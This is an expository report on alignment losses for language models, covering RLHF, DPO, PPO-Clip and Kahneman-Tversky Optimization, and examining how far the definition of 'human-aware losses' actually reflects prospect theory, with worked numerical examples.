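# Prospect theory as a model of how people judge text, and the human-aware loss functions built on it

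## Training on human feedback, and what prospect theory says

Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to predict the next word in a text. They then train it further on human feedback. People mark some of the model's answers as better than others, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the favoured ones more probable. It does this by reducing a loss, a formula that assigns a penalty to the model's behaviour on each example. Most such formulas come from statistics, but *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one based on prospect theory, the account of choice under uncertainty that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

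Kahneman and Tversky fitted prospect theory to bets on money. KTO adapts the theory's value curve to train models on judgments of text. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced KTO, wrote in their section on future work that the function for monetary gains and losses is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and they asked which function would fit language. Ethayarajh put the same question at the top of a list of open problems in *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, the slides for a guest lecture in autumn 2024.

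The shape of a loss function determines how much each training example changes the model. Suppose readers dislike a bad answer twice as much as they like a good one. If a developer trains with a loss that weights the two equally, the model will risk bad answers more often than readers would like.

### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Supervised finetuning comes next. Developers collect prompts, written $x$, together with good answers, written $y$, and train the model to make those answers likely. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

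$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the training examples. The penalty is large when the model gives a good answer a low probability.

This formula has no place for an answer that people disliked, and good demonstrations are expensive to write. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on training from human feedback, Lambert points out that judging is much easier than writing, since someone who could never write a decent poem can often tell which of two is better. The next stage therefore uses comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, which yields a preference pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ consisting of the prompt, the winner and the loser. Some interfaces allow more than a simple choice. Anthropic's early one had an eight-point scale, and the public comparison site Chatbot Arena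 let people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then trains on the ranking alone, so any record of how much better the winner was is usually discarded before training.

KTO trains on a cheaper kind of feedback, a single verdict on a single answer, such as a thumbs-up. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Contextual AI's announcement of the method, Ethayarajh argued that businesses already have many such verdicts, since a conversation with a customer either led to a sale or didn't.

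Whatever the feedback, developers usually begin this stage with two copies of the finetuned model. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, describe the arrangement. One copy is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ change during training. The other is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an anchor that stays frozen (some methods refresh it from time to time). The gap between the two on a given answer is

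$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the implied reward, and nearly everything later in this report depends on it. Its unit is the nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. An answer has an implied reward of 0.69 nats if the policy makes it twice as likely as the reference model does, and −0.69 nats if the policy makes it half as likely. At the start of training, every answer has an implied reward of zero.

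### From comparisons to a score

Training on comparisons requires some link between a choice and a score. The usual link is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every answer a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. Then the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

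The more one answer's score exceeds the other's, the more often people pick it. They pick it 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the formula assumes that only the difference between scores matters and that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. Real preferences violate both assumptions. Lambert goes further and doubts that a single stable score exists, since people's preferences drift while they are labelling and shift with the framing of the question. The model is still used because it is a convenient way to turn comparisons into a number.

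In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second neural network supplies that number. Developers train this reward model, $r_\phi$, on the preference pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which falls as the network scores winners above losers. They then adjust the policy to maximise

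$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

that is, to earn high scores without straying far from the reference model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It equals the average implied reward over the answers that the policy itself produces, so it measures drift in nats, and $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for charging it. A reward model is only accurate on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy free to wander will find odd answers that score well by accident. Without the penalty the policy may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

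The standard way to maximise this objective is an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has to sample fresh answers throughout training. It is slow and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above, for any reward $r$, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

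So the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

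The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big]$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the implied rewards of the winner and the loser. This penalty shrinks as the policy raises the winner, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the loser. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy that has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The implied rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, the difference is 1.39, and after multiplying by $\beta$ the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.139. The loss on that pair is then 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start.

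Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair's effect on the model between zero and one. The weight is near one when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong and near zero when it already ranks the pair right by a wide margin. In their experiments, a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of the same course that the loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser, so it can improve even while the winner's own probability falls, as long as the loser's falls faster. Developers still use DPO, including for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, though Lambert now regards it as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

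### Prospect theory's two parts

The method described so far doesn't draw on psychology. Maximising the average score $r$ gives a rise from 4 to 5 the same weight as a rise from −5 to −4. Prospect theory began as a critique of this kind of averaging.

Under the older theory of expected utility, a person facing a gamble weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the later and now standard version of their theory, change this in two places. People attach value to gains and losses, and not to the total wealth they would end up with. And they multiply each value by a decision weight that differs from the stated probability. For a gamble with outcomes $z_i$ the worth is

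$$V = \sum_i w_i\, v(z_i)$$

so the theory has two parts, a value function $v$ and a weighting function that supplies the $w_i$.

The value function takes an outcome measured from a reference point, the level that separates gains from losses. In a money gamble that is usually the sum the person already has. Writing $z$ for the distance from that point, the 1992 form is

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

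with a median $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25 among the 25 graduate students whose choices Tversky and Kahneman analysed.

A gain of 3 is worth $3^{0.88}$, or about 2.63, while a loss of 3 is worth $-2.25 \times 2.63$, or about −5.92. The loss hurts more than twice as much as the gain pleases, which is loss aversion, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because the exponent $\alpha$ is below one, each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. This is diminishing sensitivity. A gain of 6, for example, is worth only 4.84, less than two separate gains of 3. The effect is fairly mild at 0.88 (a straight line would have an exponent of 1), so for ordinary stakes the function's shape comes mostly from the kink at zero.

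The value function can explain some caution that expected value cannot. Liu and colleagues use the example of a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 otherwise. Its expected value is $60, yet most people would accept a much smaller sure gain instead. With the 1992 median parameters and unweighted probabilities, the value function makes the gamble equivalent to a sure gain of about $30.

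The other part of prospect theory, probability weighting, describes how people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones. KTO leaves it out on the ground that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. Liu and colleagues include it by assuming that the distortion has the same shape for text as for money.

Applying the value function to text requires a quantity to replace dollars. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the implied reward, so an answer counts as a gain to the extent that the policy has made it more probable than the reference model did, compared with some baseline. This substitution is strange because a reader sees only the text, not its log-probability under the two models. The justification is the equation for $r(x,y)$ in the derivation of DPO, which shows that for a perfectly optimised policy, $\beta$ times the implied reward equals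 the true reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Relying on that equation raises two problems. First, it holds for the optimal policy, and the policy is short of the optimum throughout training. Early on, superb and terrible answers whose probabilities training has barely changed all have an implied reward of about zero. Second, the leftover term cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, but it matters for a value function, because shifting every reward up or down moves answers across the line between gain and loss.

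Suppose two answers score 5 and 4, with the reference point at zero. The 1992 value function puts their felt values about 0.73 apart. If both scores drop by 9, to −4 and −5, the felt gap grows to 1.65, because both answers are now losses. Under Bradley-Terry, people should pick the better answer 73% of the time in both cases, because the scores still differ by 1. Fitting that model to preference pairs therefore cannot show where the readers' reference point lies.

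### Three claims

Discussions of KTO and its relatives tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

1. Some losses that developers already use, DPO among them, resemble a prospect-theory value function in shape.
2. Losses with such a shape train better models than losses without it.
3. People judge text by that function.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and the clipped form of PPO belong to a family they name human-aware losses, and they plot the value functions that these losses imply beside the Kahneman-Tversky curve. The shapes can be compared mathematically, without human subjects, and they are loosely similar. In DPO the value of a margin $m$ between winner and loser is $\log\sigma(m)$. Raising $m$ from 0 to 3 increases this value by 0.64, and lowering $m$ from 0 to −3 decreases it by 2.36, so the decrease is 3.7 times the increase. For a margin of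 1 the ratio is only 1.6, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function it is 2.25 at every size. DPO's curve follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, and nobody added loss aversion on purpose.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also compared two human-aware losses with two others and found the human-aware pair at least as good at every size, though the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. GPT-4, another language model, judged that comparison. A loss can also train well for reasons unrelated to readers' psychology, for instance because its flat stretches keep mislabelled examples from doing damage.

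The paper's sentence on "the relative goodness of text" puts the claim about people in doubt, and the results on models can't settle it. Even so, the paper's conclusion suggests that successful losses work in part because "they reflect human biases in decision-making", and Ethayarajh told the lecture audience that the best-performing losses "capture key cognitive biases". Both statements rely on an inference from similar curves and good results to a fact about people. That inference also requires that people have these biases *when they read*, which evidence from bets on money can't show.

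Evidence for that premise has to come from people judging text, and it has to record how much better or worse an answer seemed to them. Standard preference data mostly lacks this. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues, for other reasons, that developers should collect feedback on the size of preferences as well as their direction. Researchers could use such data to look for a reference point in readers' judgments, then check whether an answer that falls short of it bothers readers more than one that exceeds it by the same amount pleases them. They might find a loss aversion of 2.25, a different value, or no loss aversion at all.

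## The definition of a human-aware loss, and which losses meet it

Whether existing losses resemble a prospect-theory value function depends on how strictly resemblance is defined. Ethayarajh and colleagues informally describe human-aware losses as those that reflect Tversky and Kahneman's model of human decisions. Their formal definition, Definition 3.4 of the KTO paper, has had several wordings, and the current one requires much less than the informal description suggests.

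### The terms of the definition

A loss $f$ takes the policy and the reference model and returns a number. It is human-aware if one can write it in the form

$$f(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C_D$$

where $D$ is the feedback data. The first ingredient is the implied reward, now with a scaling factor in front:

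$$r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The normalising factor $l(y)$ can be any positive number. DPO sets it to $\beta$ for every answer, and KTO sets it to 1. It can also vary with the answer. For example, dividing by the number of tokens would stop long answers from getting extreme rewards just because they are long.

The term subtracted from the reward is the reference point, $z_0$. It is the average implied reward of alternative answers $y'$ drawn from a distribution $Q$. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it as the reward a person expects, with $Q$ representing the examples that person treats as the baseline. If an answer has an implied reward of 0.69 nats and the alternatives average 0.20, the answer is a gain of 0.49. If the alternatives average 1.00, the same answer is a loss of 0.31.

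The value function $v$ turns this gain or loss into felt value. It must be non-decreasing, so a higher reward can't feel worse than a lower one. The coefficient $a_{x,y}$ can be any nonzero number. It is negative for desirable answers, so that reducing the loss increases their value, and positive for undesirable ones. The constant $C_D$ depends only on the data and has no effect on training. Apart from $Q$, none of these ingredients may depend on the policy or the reference model.

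### Why the outcome is in nats

The implied reward, which takes the place of money, is the drop in surprisal from the reference model to the policy. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, so less likely text has higher surprisal. If an answer has a surprisal of 6.9 nats under the reference model and 6.2 under the policy, its implied reward is 0.7 when $l = 1$.

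Ethayarajh and colleagues think this unit follows naturally from how developers build language models, since next-token prediction already consists of reducing surprisal. They also expect the quantity to behave like a reward during training, rising for desirable answers and falling for undesirable ones, but they report that the implied rewards of both kinds of answer fall when the learning rate is too high.

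Their other argument uses the equation from the derivation of DPO, in which the implied reward differs from the true reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$. If $Q$ contains only answers to the same prompt, this term is the same in the answer's own reward and in the average that serves as the reference point, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The input to $v$ is then the answer's true reward minus the average true reward of the alternatives. An earlier wording of the definition let $Q$ include other prompts as well, in which case the term generally does not cancel.

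### DPO

To show that DPO qualifies, Ethayarajh and colleagues define $Q$ to put all its weight on the rejected answer $y_l$. The reference point is then the implied reward of $y_l$, and the preferred answer's gain is its own implied reward minus that reference point. The value function is $\log\sigma$, the logarithm of the logistic function, the coefficient is −1, and the constant is zero. Substituting these into the definition gives exactly the DPO loss.

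In the earlier example, where the policy doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the winner's scaled reward is 0.069 and the reference point is −0.069. The gain is the difference between them.

Read as psychology, DPO's loss describes a person who judges an answer only against the one it beat. This person's value curve also differs from Kahneman and Tversky's for losses. With $\log\sigma$, the first three units of loss lower value by 0.62, 0.81 and 0.92, so each unit lowers it by more than the last. In the 1992 function with median parameters, the drops shrink from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.78. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this difference because a minority of people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments avoided risk among losses as well as gains, which implies a value curve that is concave throughout, like DPO's.

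### PPO-Clip

PPO-Clip, the clipped form of PPO, needs a more elaborate proof because it works on single tokens. The algorithm gives each sampled token an advantage $A$, an estimate of the extra benefit from producing that token at that point in the text. Let $q$ be the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the policy before the update. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

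where clip replaces any ratio outside the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest edge of the band. For a token with a positive advantage, the policy gains by making it more probable, but only until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$. For a token with a negative advantage, it gains by making it less probable until the ratio reaches $1-\epsilon$.

The proof covers a single update, with the advantages held fixed and the earlier policy as the reference model. The implied reward of a token is then $z = \log q$. The value function is $\min(e^z, 1+\epsilon)$ for a positive advantage and $\max(e^z, 1-\epsilon)$ for a negative one. As $z$ increases, the first rises and then levels off, while the second stays level and then rises, so neither ever decreases. The coefficient is $-A$ in both cases.

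This only reproduces the loss if the reference point is exactly zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore construct a $Q$ that makes it zero. If one averages the implied reward over tokens drawn from the policy, the result is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If one averages it over tokens drawn from the reference model, the result is minus a KL divergence, which is never positive. Some blend of the two models must then give an average of zero. Writing $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the two averages, the policy's share of the blend is

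$$\alpha = \frac{-m_{\text{ref}}}{m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The tokens' implied rewards are 0.470 and −0.916 nats, which average 0.193 under the policy and −0.223 under the reference model. A blend of 54% policy and 46% reference model brings the average to zero, and it gives the two tokens probabilities of 66% and 34%.

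The proof is sound, but it is hard to see the blend as anybody's baseline, because it changes whenever the policy changes and concerns single tokens, which readers don't judge. The construction also works for whole answers, and for any two models whose KL divergences are finite. Any loss that depends on implied rewards can therefore have a reference point of zero, so the requirement that a reference point exist excludes none of them.

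### The losses that fail

The definition excludes some losses, and a quick test can identify losses that don't meet it. If the policy and the reference model are the same model, every implied reward is zero, so the reference point is also zero and the loss reduces to the average of $a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}(0)$ plus $C_D$. None of these quantities depends on which model is used, so a human-aware loss must give the same value whichever model serves as both the policy and the reference model.

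DPO passes because the margin is always zero, so the loss is always $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The proof in the KTO paper gives the result as zero, which is the value of the margin, not the loss. PPO-Clip also passes because every ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage.

Conditional supervised finetuning (CSFT) does not meet the definition, because its loss does not depend on a reference model. Developers put a special token in front of each training answer to mark it as good or bad, and train the model to predict the marked text. When they later use the model, they supply the "good" token. The loss is ordinary surprisal. A model that gives a marked answer a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on it, and a model that gives it 20% has a loss of 1.61, whatever the reference model is.

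Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) has two terms. The calibration term penalises the policy unless it makes the winner more probable than the loser by some margin $\delta$:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \delta - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

The other is a finetuning term that keeps text sampled from the reference model probable. When $\delta = 1$ and the two models are equal, the calibration term is 1 if they assign the winner and loser the same probability, but 0.31 if they assign the winner twice the loser's probability. The finetuning term also varies, because it becomes the average surprisal of the model's own text, which is low for a model that always gives the same answer and high for one with varied answers. Both of SLiC's terms therefore fail to meet the definition.

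These losses all fail because they don't use the reference model. We can set the reference model equal to any policy without changing such a loss, so the loss could pass the test only if it were the same for every policy, and then it couldn't train anything. The definition therefore rules out every useful loss that omits the reference model.

That is a real restriction, but it can separate losses that train a model identically. Take the supervised finetuning loss and subtract the reference model's loss on the same data:

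$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

This loss is the negative of the average implied reward. It fits the definition with $v(z) = z$, a coefficient of −1 and the blended $Q$ from the PPO-Clip proof. As long as the reference model stays frozen, the subtracted term is constant, so the new loss updates the policy exactly as ordinary finetuning does. Yet the new loss meets the definition and ordinary finetuning doesn't. The same subtraction turns conditional finetuning into a human-aware loss. So if human-aware losses train better models than conditional finetuning does, the reason must be a more specific property than meeting the definition.

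SLiC's calibration term is also a borderline case. It has the required form if one assumes a reference model that gives every output the same probability, because that constant cancels from the difference between winner and loser. Ethayarajh and colleagues try the same assumption in a memory-saving version of KTO. Whether SLiC's term qualifies as a human-aware loss depends on whether such an assumed model counts as a reference model.

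### How the definition changed

The "HA" in HALO originally stood for "human-centered". Contextual AI's page for one of its models cites a 2023 technical report by Ethayarajh, Xu, Jurafsky and Kiela titled "Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)". The KTO paper changed "human-centered" to "human-aware". A copy of the project's code library is still headed *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, though its description uses the new name. The description also lists ORPO among the human-aware losses, but ORPO doesn't meet the definition because it uses no reference model.

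In the paper's first version, the reward didn't have to involve a reference model. It could be any function with trainable parameters. The definition also required the reward to rank outputs in the same order as the preferences it implied, but every function does this. The value function had to be non-decreasing and concave for gains, meaning that each further gain adds no more value than the one before. By May 2024, other researchers had repeated this definition in *Less for More*, a paper on models that write captions for molecules.

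Under that definition, Ethayarajh and colleagues counted DPO, PPO-Clip and SLiC as human-aware losses. For SLiC, they used the log-probability of an answer as its reward and the rejected answer as the reference point, and their proof covered only the calibration term of the loss.

The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2024 as *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*. In the published text, Ethayarajh and colleagues claim only DPO and PPO-Clip as human-aware losses. Later definitions of the reward include the reference model, which excludes SLiC. One version of the human-aware loss definition required the loss to be linear in $v$, while Ethayarajh's lecture slides from autumn 2024 restricted the coefficient of $v$ to −1 or +1. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which adapts human-aware losses to continuous control,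 still uses the restricted coefficient.

The original proof for PPO-Clip had three faults:

1. It put the advantage inside the value function. For a negative advantage, the function then decreased as the reward rose, which the definition forbade.
2. For a positive advantage, the function wasn't concave for gains. The exponential $e^z$ curves upward until it reaches the cap, so each further gain adds more value than the last.
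3. It made the reference point only approximately zero, by arguing that the two models should hardly differ on text that comes after the end of an answer.

The current version includes a note about revisions to its proofs and wording. In this version, the coefficient contains the advantage, and the blended $Q$ makes the reference point exactly zero. The definition no longer requires concavity, which removes the second fault. The theorem about PPO-Clip is now correct, but it places PPO-Clip in a broader family than the first version did.

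### How much membership says

Ethayarajh and colleagues name three salient qualities of a value function in prospect theory: a reference point, diminishing sensitivity to gains, and loss aversion. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* gives the same three as the principles behind human-aware losses. The current definition requires only the reference point, and a suitable $Q$ can always set that point to zero. The straight line $v(z) = z$ qualifies, although it has neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion.

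PPO-Clip is a human-aware loss, but its value function differs considerably from the Kahneman-Tversky curve. Consider a token with an advantage of 1 and the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. A rise of 0.1 nats in the token's implied reward adds 0.105 to the value, and a fall of 0.1 nats subtracts 0.095, so a small gain counts slightly more than an equal loss. For larger changes, the loss counts more because clipping caps the gain. A rise of one nat adds only 0.20, while a fall of one nat subtracts 0.63.

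In their own experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a much wider band, from 0.25 to 4, worked best. With that band, a rise of one nat adds 1.72 and a fall of one nat subtracts 0.63. For tokens with a positive advantage, a gain therefore outweighs an equal loss at every size, which is the opposite of loss aversion. For tokens with a negative advantage, a rise in probability is the bad outcome and counts for more, so the same loss function can imply loss aversion for these tokens.

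The definition lets $v$ change from one training example to the next. PPO-Clip meets the definition only because of this, since its value function depends on the sign of the advantage. As a result, a human-aware loss may not imply a single curve that a psychologist could compare with people's judgments. DPO uses one curve throughout, so the comparison at least makes sense there.

Ethayarajh and colleagues leave much of the definition open for three reasons. The 1992 curve is a median, and individuals differ from it. Later researchers have proposed other formulas for the value function. Different uses of a language model may also call for different attitudes to risk, and Ethayarajh's slides give a financial advice bot and a video game character as examples. He concludes from this that no single loss is ideal.

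These are good reasons not to fix $\lambda$ at 2.25 for every application, but weaker reasons to set no condition on loss aversion or curvature. A family that includes every non-decreasing curve will include many that don't describe how anyone judges gains and losses.

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain in a footnote that "human-aware" is an analogy with "hardware-aware", a term for methods that engineers design around the limits of their hardware. They add that they are not claiming a simple loss function is "fully aware of human behavior". By that analogy, the designer of a human-aware loss takes account of people's biases. DPO fits this sense poorly because its curve came from the Bradley-Terry formula. KTO fits it better because its designers began with the Kahneman-Tversky value function and altered it for training.

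## How KTO turns the value function into a loss

Each training example for KTO consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a label, desirable or undesirable. For example, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation, pairs the prompt "The sky is" with the answer "blue" and labels the answer desirable. The loss assigns a value to each example, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average value. Ethayarajh and colleagues built this loss by changing the 1992 value function piece by piece.

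### From a power function to a sigmoid

Let $z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$ be an answer's implied reward, in nats, minus the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose not to apply the 1992 value function directly to $z$ because the function's exponent makes it numerically unstable to optimise.

The power function for gains causes trouble at the first step of training. Training changes a model in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope of this function is $0.88\,z^{-0.12}$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Before training, every implied reward is zero and so is the reference point, so every example starts where the slope is infinite.

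The replacement is the logistic function $\sigma$, or sigmoid, which also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and is steepest in the middle, where it equals 0.5. Like the 1992 function, it is concave for gains and convex for losses, so it keeps diminishing sensitivity in both directions.

A parameter $\beta$ replaces the exponent and sets the curvature. The value of a gain $z$ is now $\sigma(\beta z)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gain of 10 nats raises the value from 0.5 to 0.73. With $\beta = 1$, the same gain raises it to 0.99995, and further gains add almost nothing. A larger $\beta$ therefore describes a person who is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses. As in DPO, a larger $\beta$ also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues use 0.1 because it came close to the best results on most datasets,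 so they based the curvature on how well trained models performed rather than on people's judgments of text.

The exponent and $\beta$ also work differently. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every value in the 1992 function by a factor of 57.5, so an exponent of 0.88 describes the same person in either unit. The sigmoid has a scale of $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats at the usual setting. The curve is almost straight well within that distance of its center and almost flat well beyond it.

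That leaves loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the single coefficient $\lambda$ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. The value of an example is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

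and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. Subtracting the value from $\lambda_y$ means that a lower loss is a higher value, and it keeps the loss from going below zero.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, both weights are 1, an answer has an implied reward of 5 nats, and the reference point is 2 nats. The policy is then about 148 times as likely as the reference model to give this answer, and the reward is 3 nats above the reference point. If the answer is labelled desirable, its value is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 0.574, and the loss is 0.426. If it is labelled undesirable, its value is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.426, and the loss is 0.574. Training can lower the loss by making the answer more likely if it is desirable, or less likely if it is undesirable.

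Because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, the loss on an undesirable answer simplifies to $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta z)$. KTO therefore applies the same rising curve to every example, and the label determines whether training moves the answer up or down the curve. In this form, the loss directly fits the definition of a human-aware loss, with a coefficient of $-\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $+\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Unlike PPO-Clip, it doesn't need separate curves for good and bad outcomes.

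An answer's label determines which of the two lines of the value function applies, though it is easy to misread them as one line for gains and one for losses. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) prints a version that picks the line by whether the implied reward is above or below the reference point. Taken literally, that version would give the answer in the example a value of 0.574 under either label, and training would make the answer more likely even if readers hated it. The mistake is only in the notation, since the paper's comparison of KTO with DPO uses the correct form.

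### What the reference point stands for

DPO can use the rejected answer as its reference point, but KTO's data may contain only one answer to each prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead assume that people judge an answer against all the answers the model could have given. They set the reference point to the average implied reward of the policy's own answers:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

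KTO's reference point is the KL divergence term in the RLHF objective. It starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so an answer whose implied reward stays the same can count as a gain early in training and as a loss later.

The first version of the paper used a wider baseline of every prompt and answer a person has seen. To reduce that to a KL divergence, Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that the expected value of the partition function $Z(x)$ across prompts is zero. But $Z(x)$ is a sum of positive terms, so its average can't be zero. The derivation requires the average of its *logarithm* to be zero, and there is no particular reason it should be. The current formula avoids the assumption by averaging over answers to the same prompt.

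### The estimate from mismatched pairs

Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. Sampling answers from the policy would give a good estimate, but a model writes an answer one token at a time, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues use answers that are already in the training batch. They shift the answers along by one, so that each prompt gets the next prompt's answer and the last prompt gets the first one's. They then average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero:

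$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $y_{m+1}$ means $y_1$. In a mismatched pair, a question about cooking pasta might get an answer about income tax. If a batch of four has mismatched rewards of 3.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5 nats, the estimate is 2 nats, which all four examples share as their reference point. Scoring existing text takes one pass through each model, so this method needs much less compute than sampling.

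The estimate is biased for two reasons. First, it is clipped at zero. If the average is −1 in one batch and +1 in the next, their mean is 0, but clipping changes the −1 to 0 and raises the mean to 0.5. Second, the mismatched answers don't come from the policy, and the average implied reward equals the KL divergence only for answers that do. In the earlier example, the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%, so the KL divergence is 0.193 nats. If the two tokens are equally common in the training data, their average implied reward is −0.223, and clipping makes the estimate zero.

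Sharing one reference point across a batch also means that the prompt-dependent term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels, because mismatched pairs average over many prompts. A good or bad answer can therefore land on the wrong side of the reference point because of its prompt.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased but defend it on psychological grounds. The people whose judgments KTO is supposed to model don't see everything the policy might write either. They would also form a biased reference point, giving too much weight to answers that had recently received feedback, regardless of the prompt. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman described a habit of this kind, which they named the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

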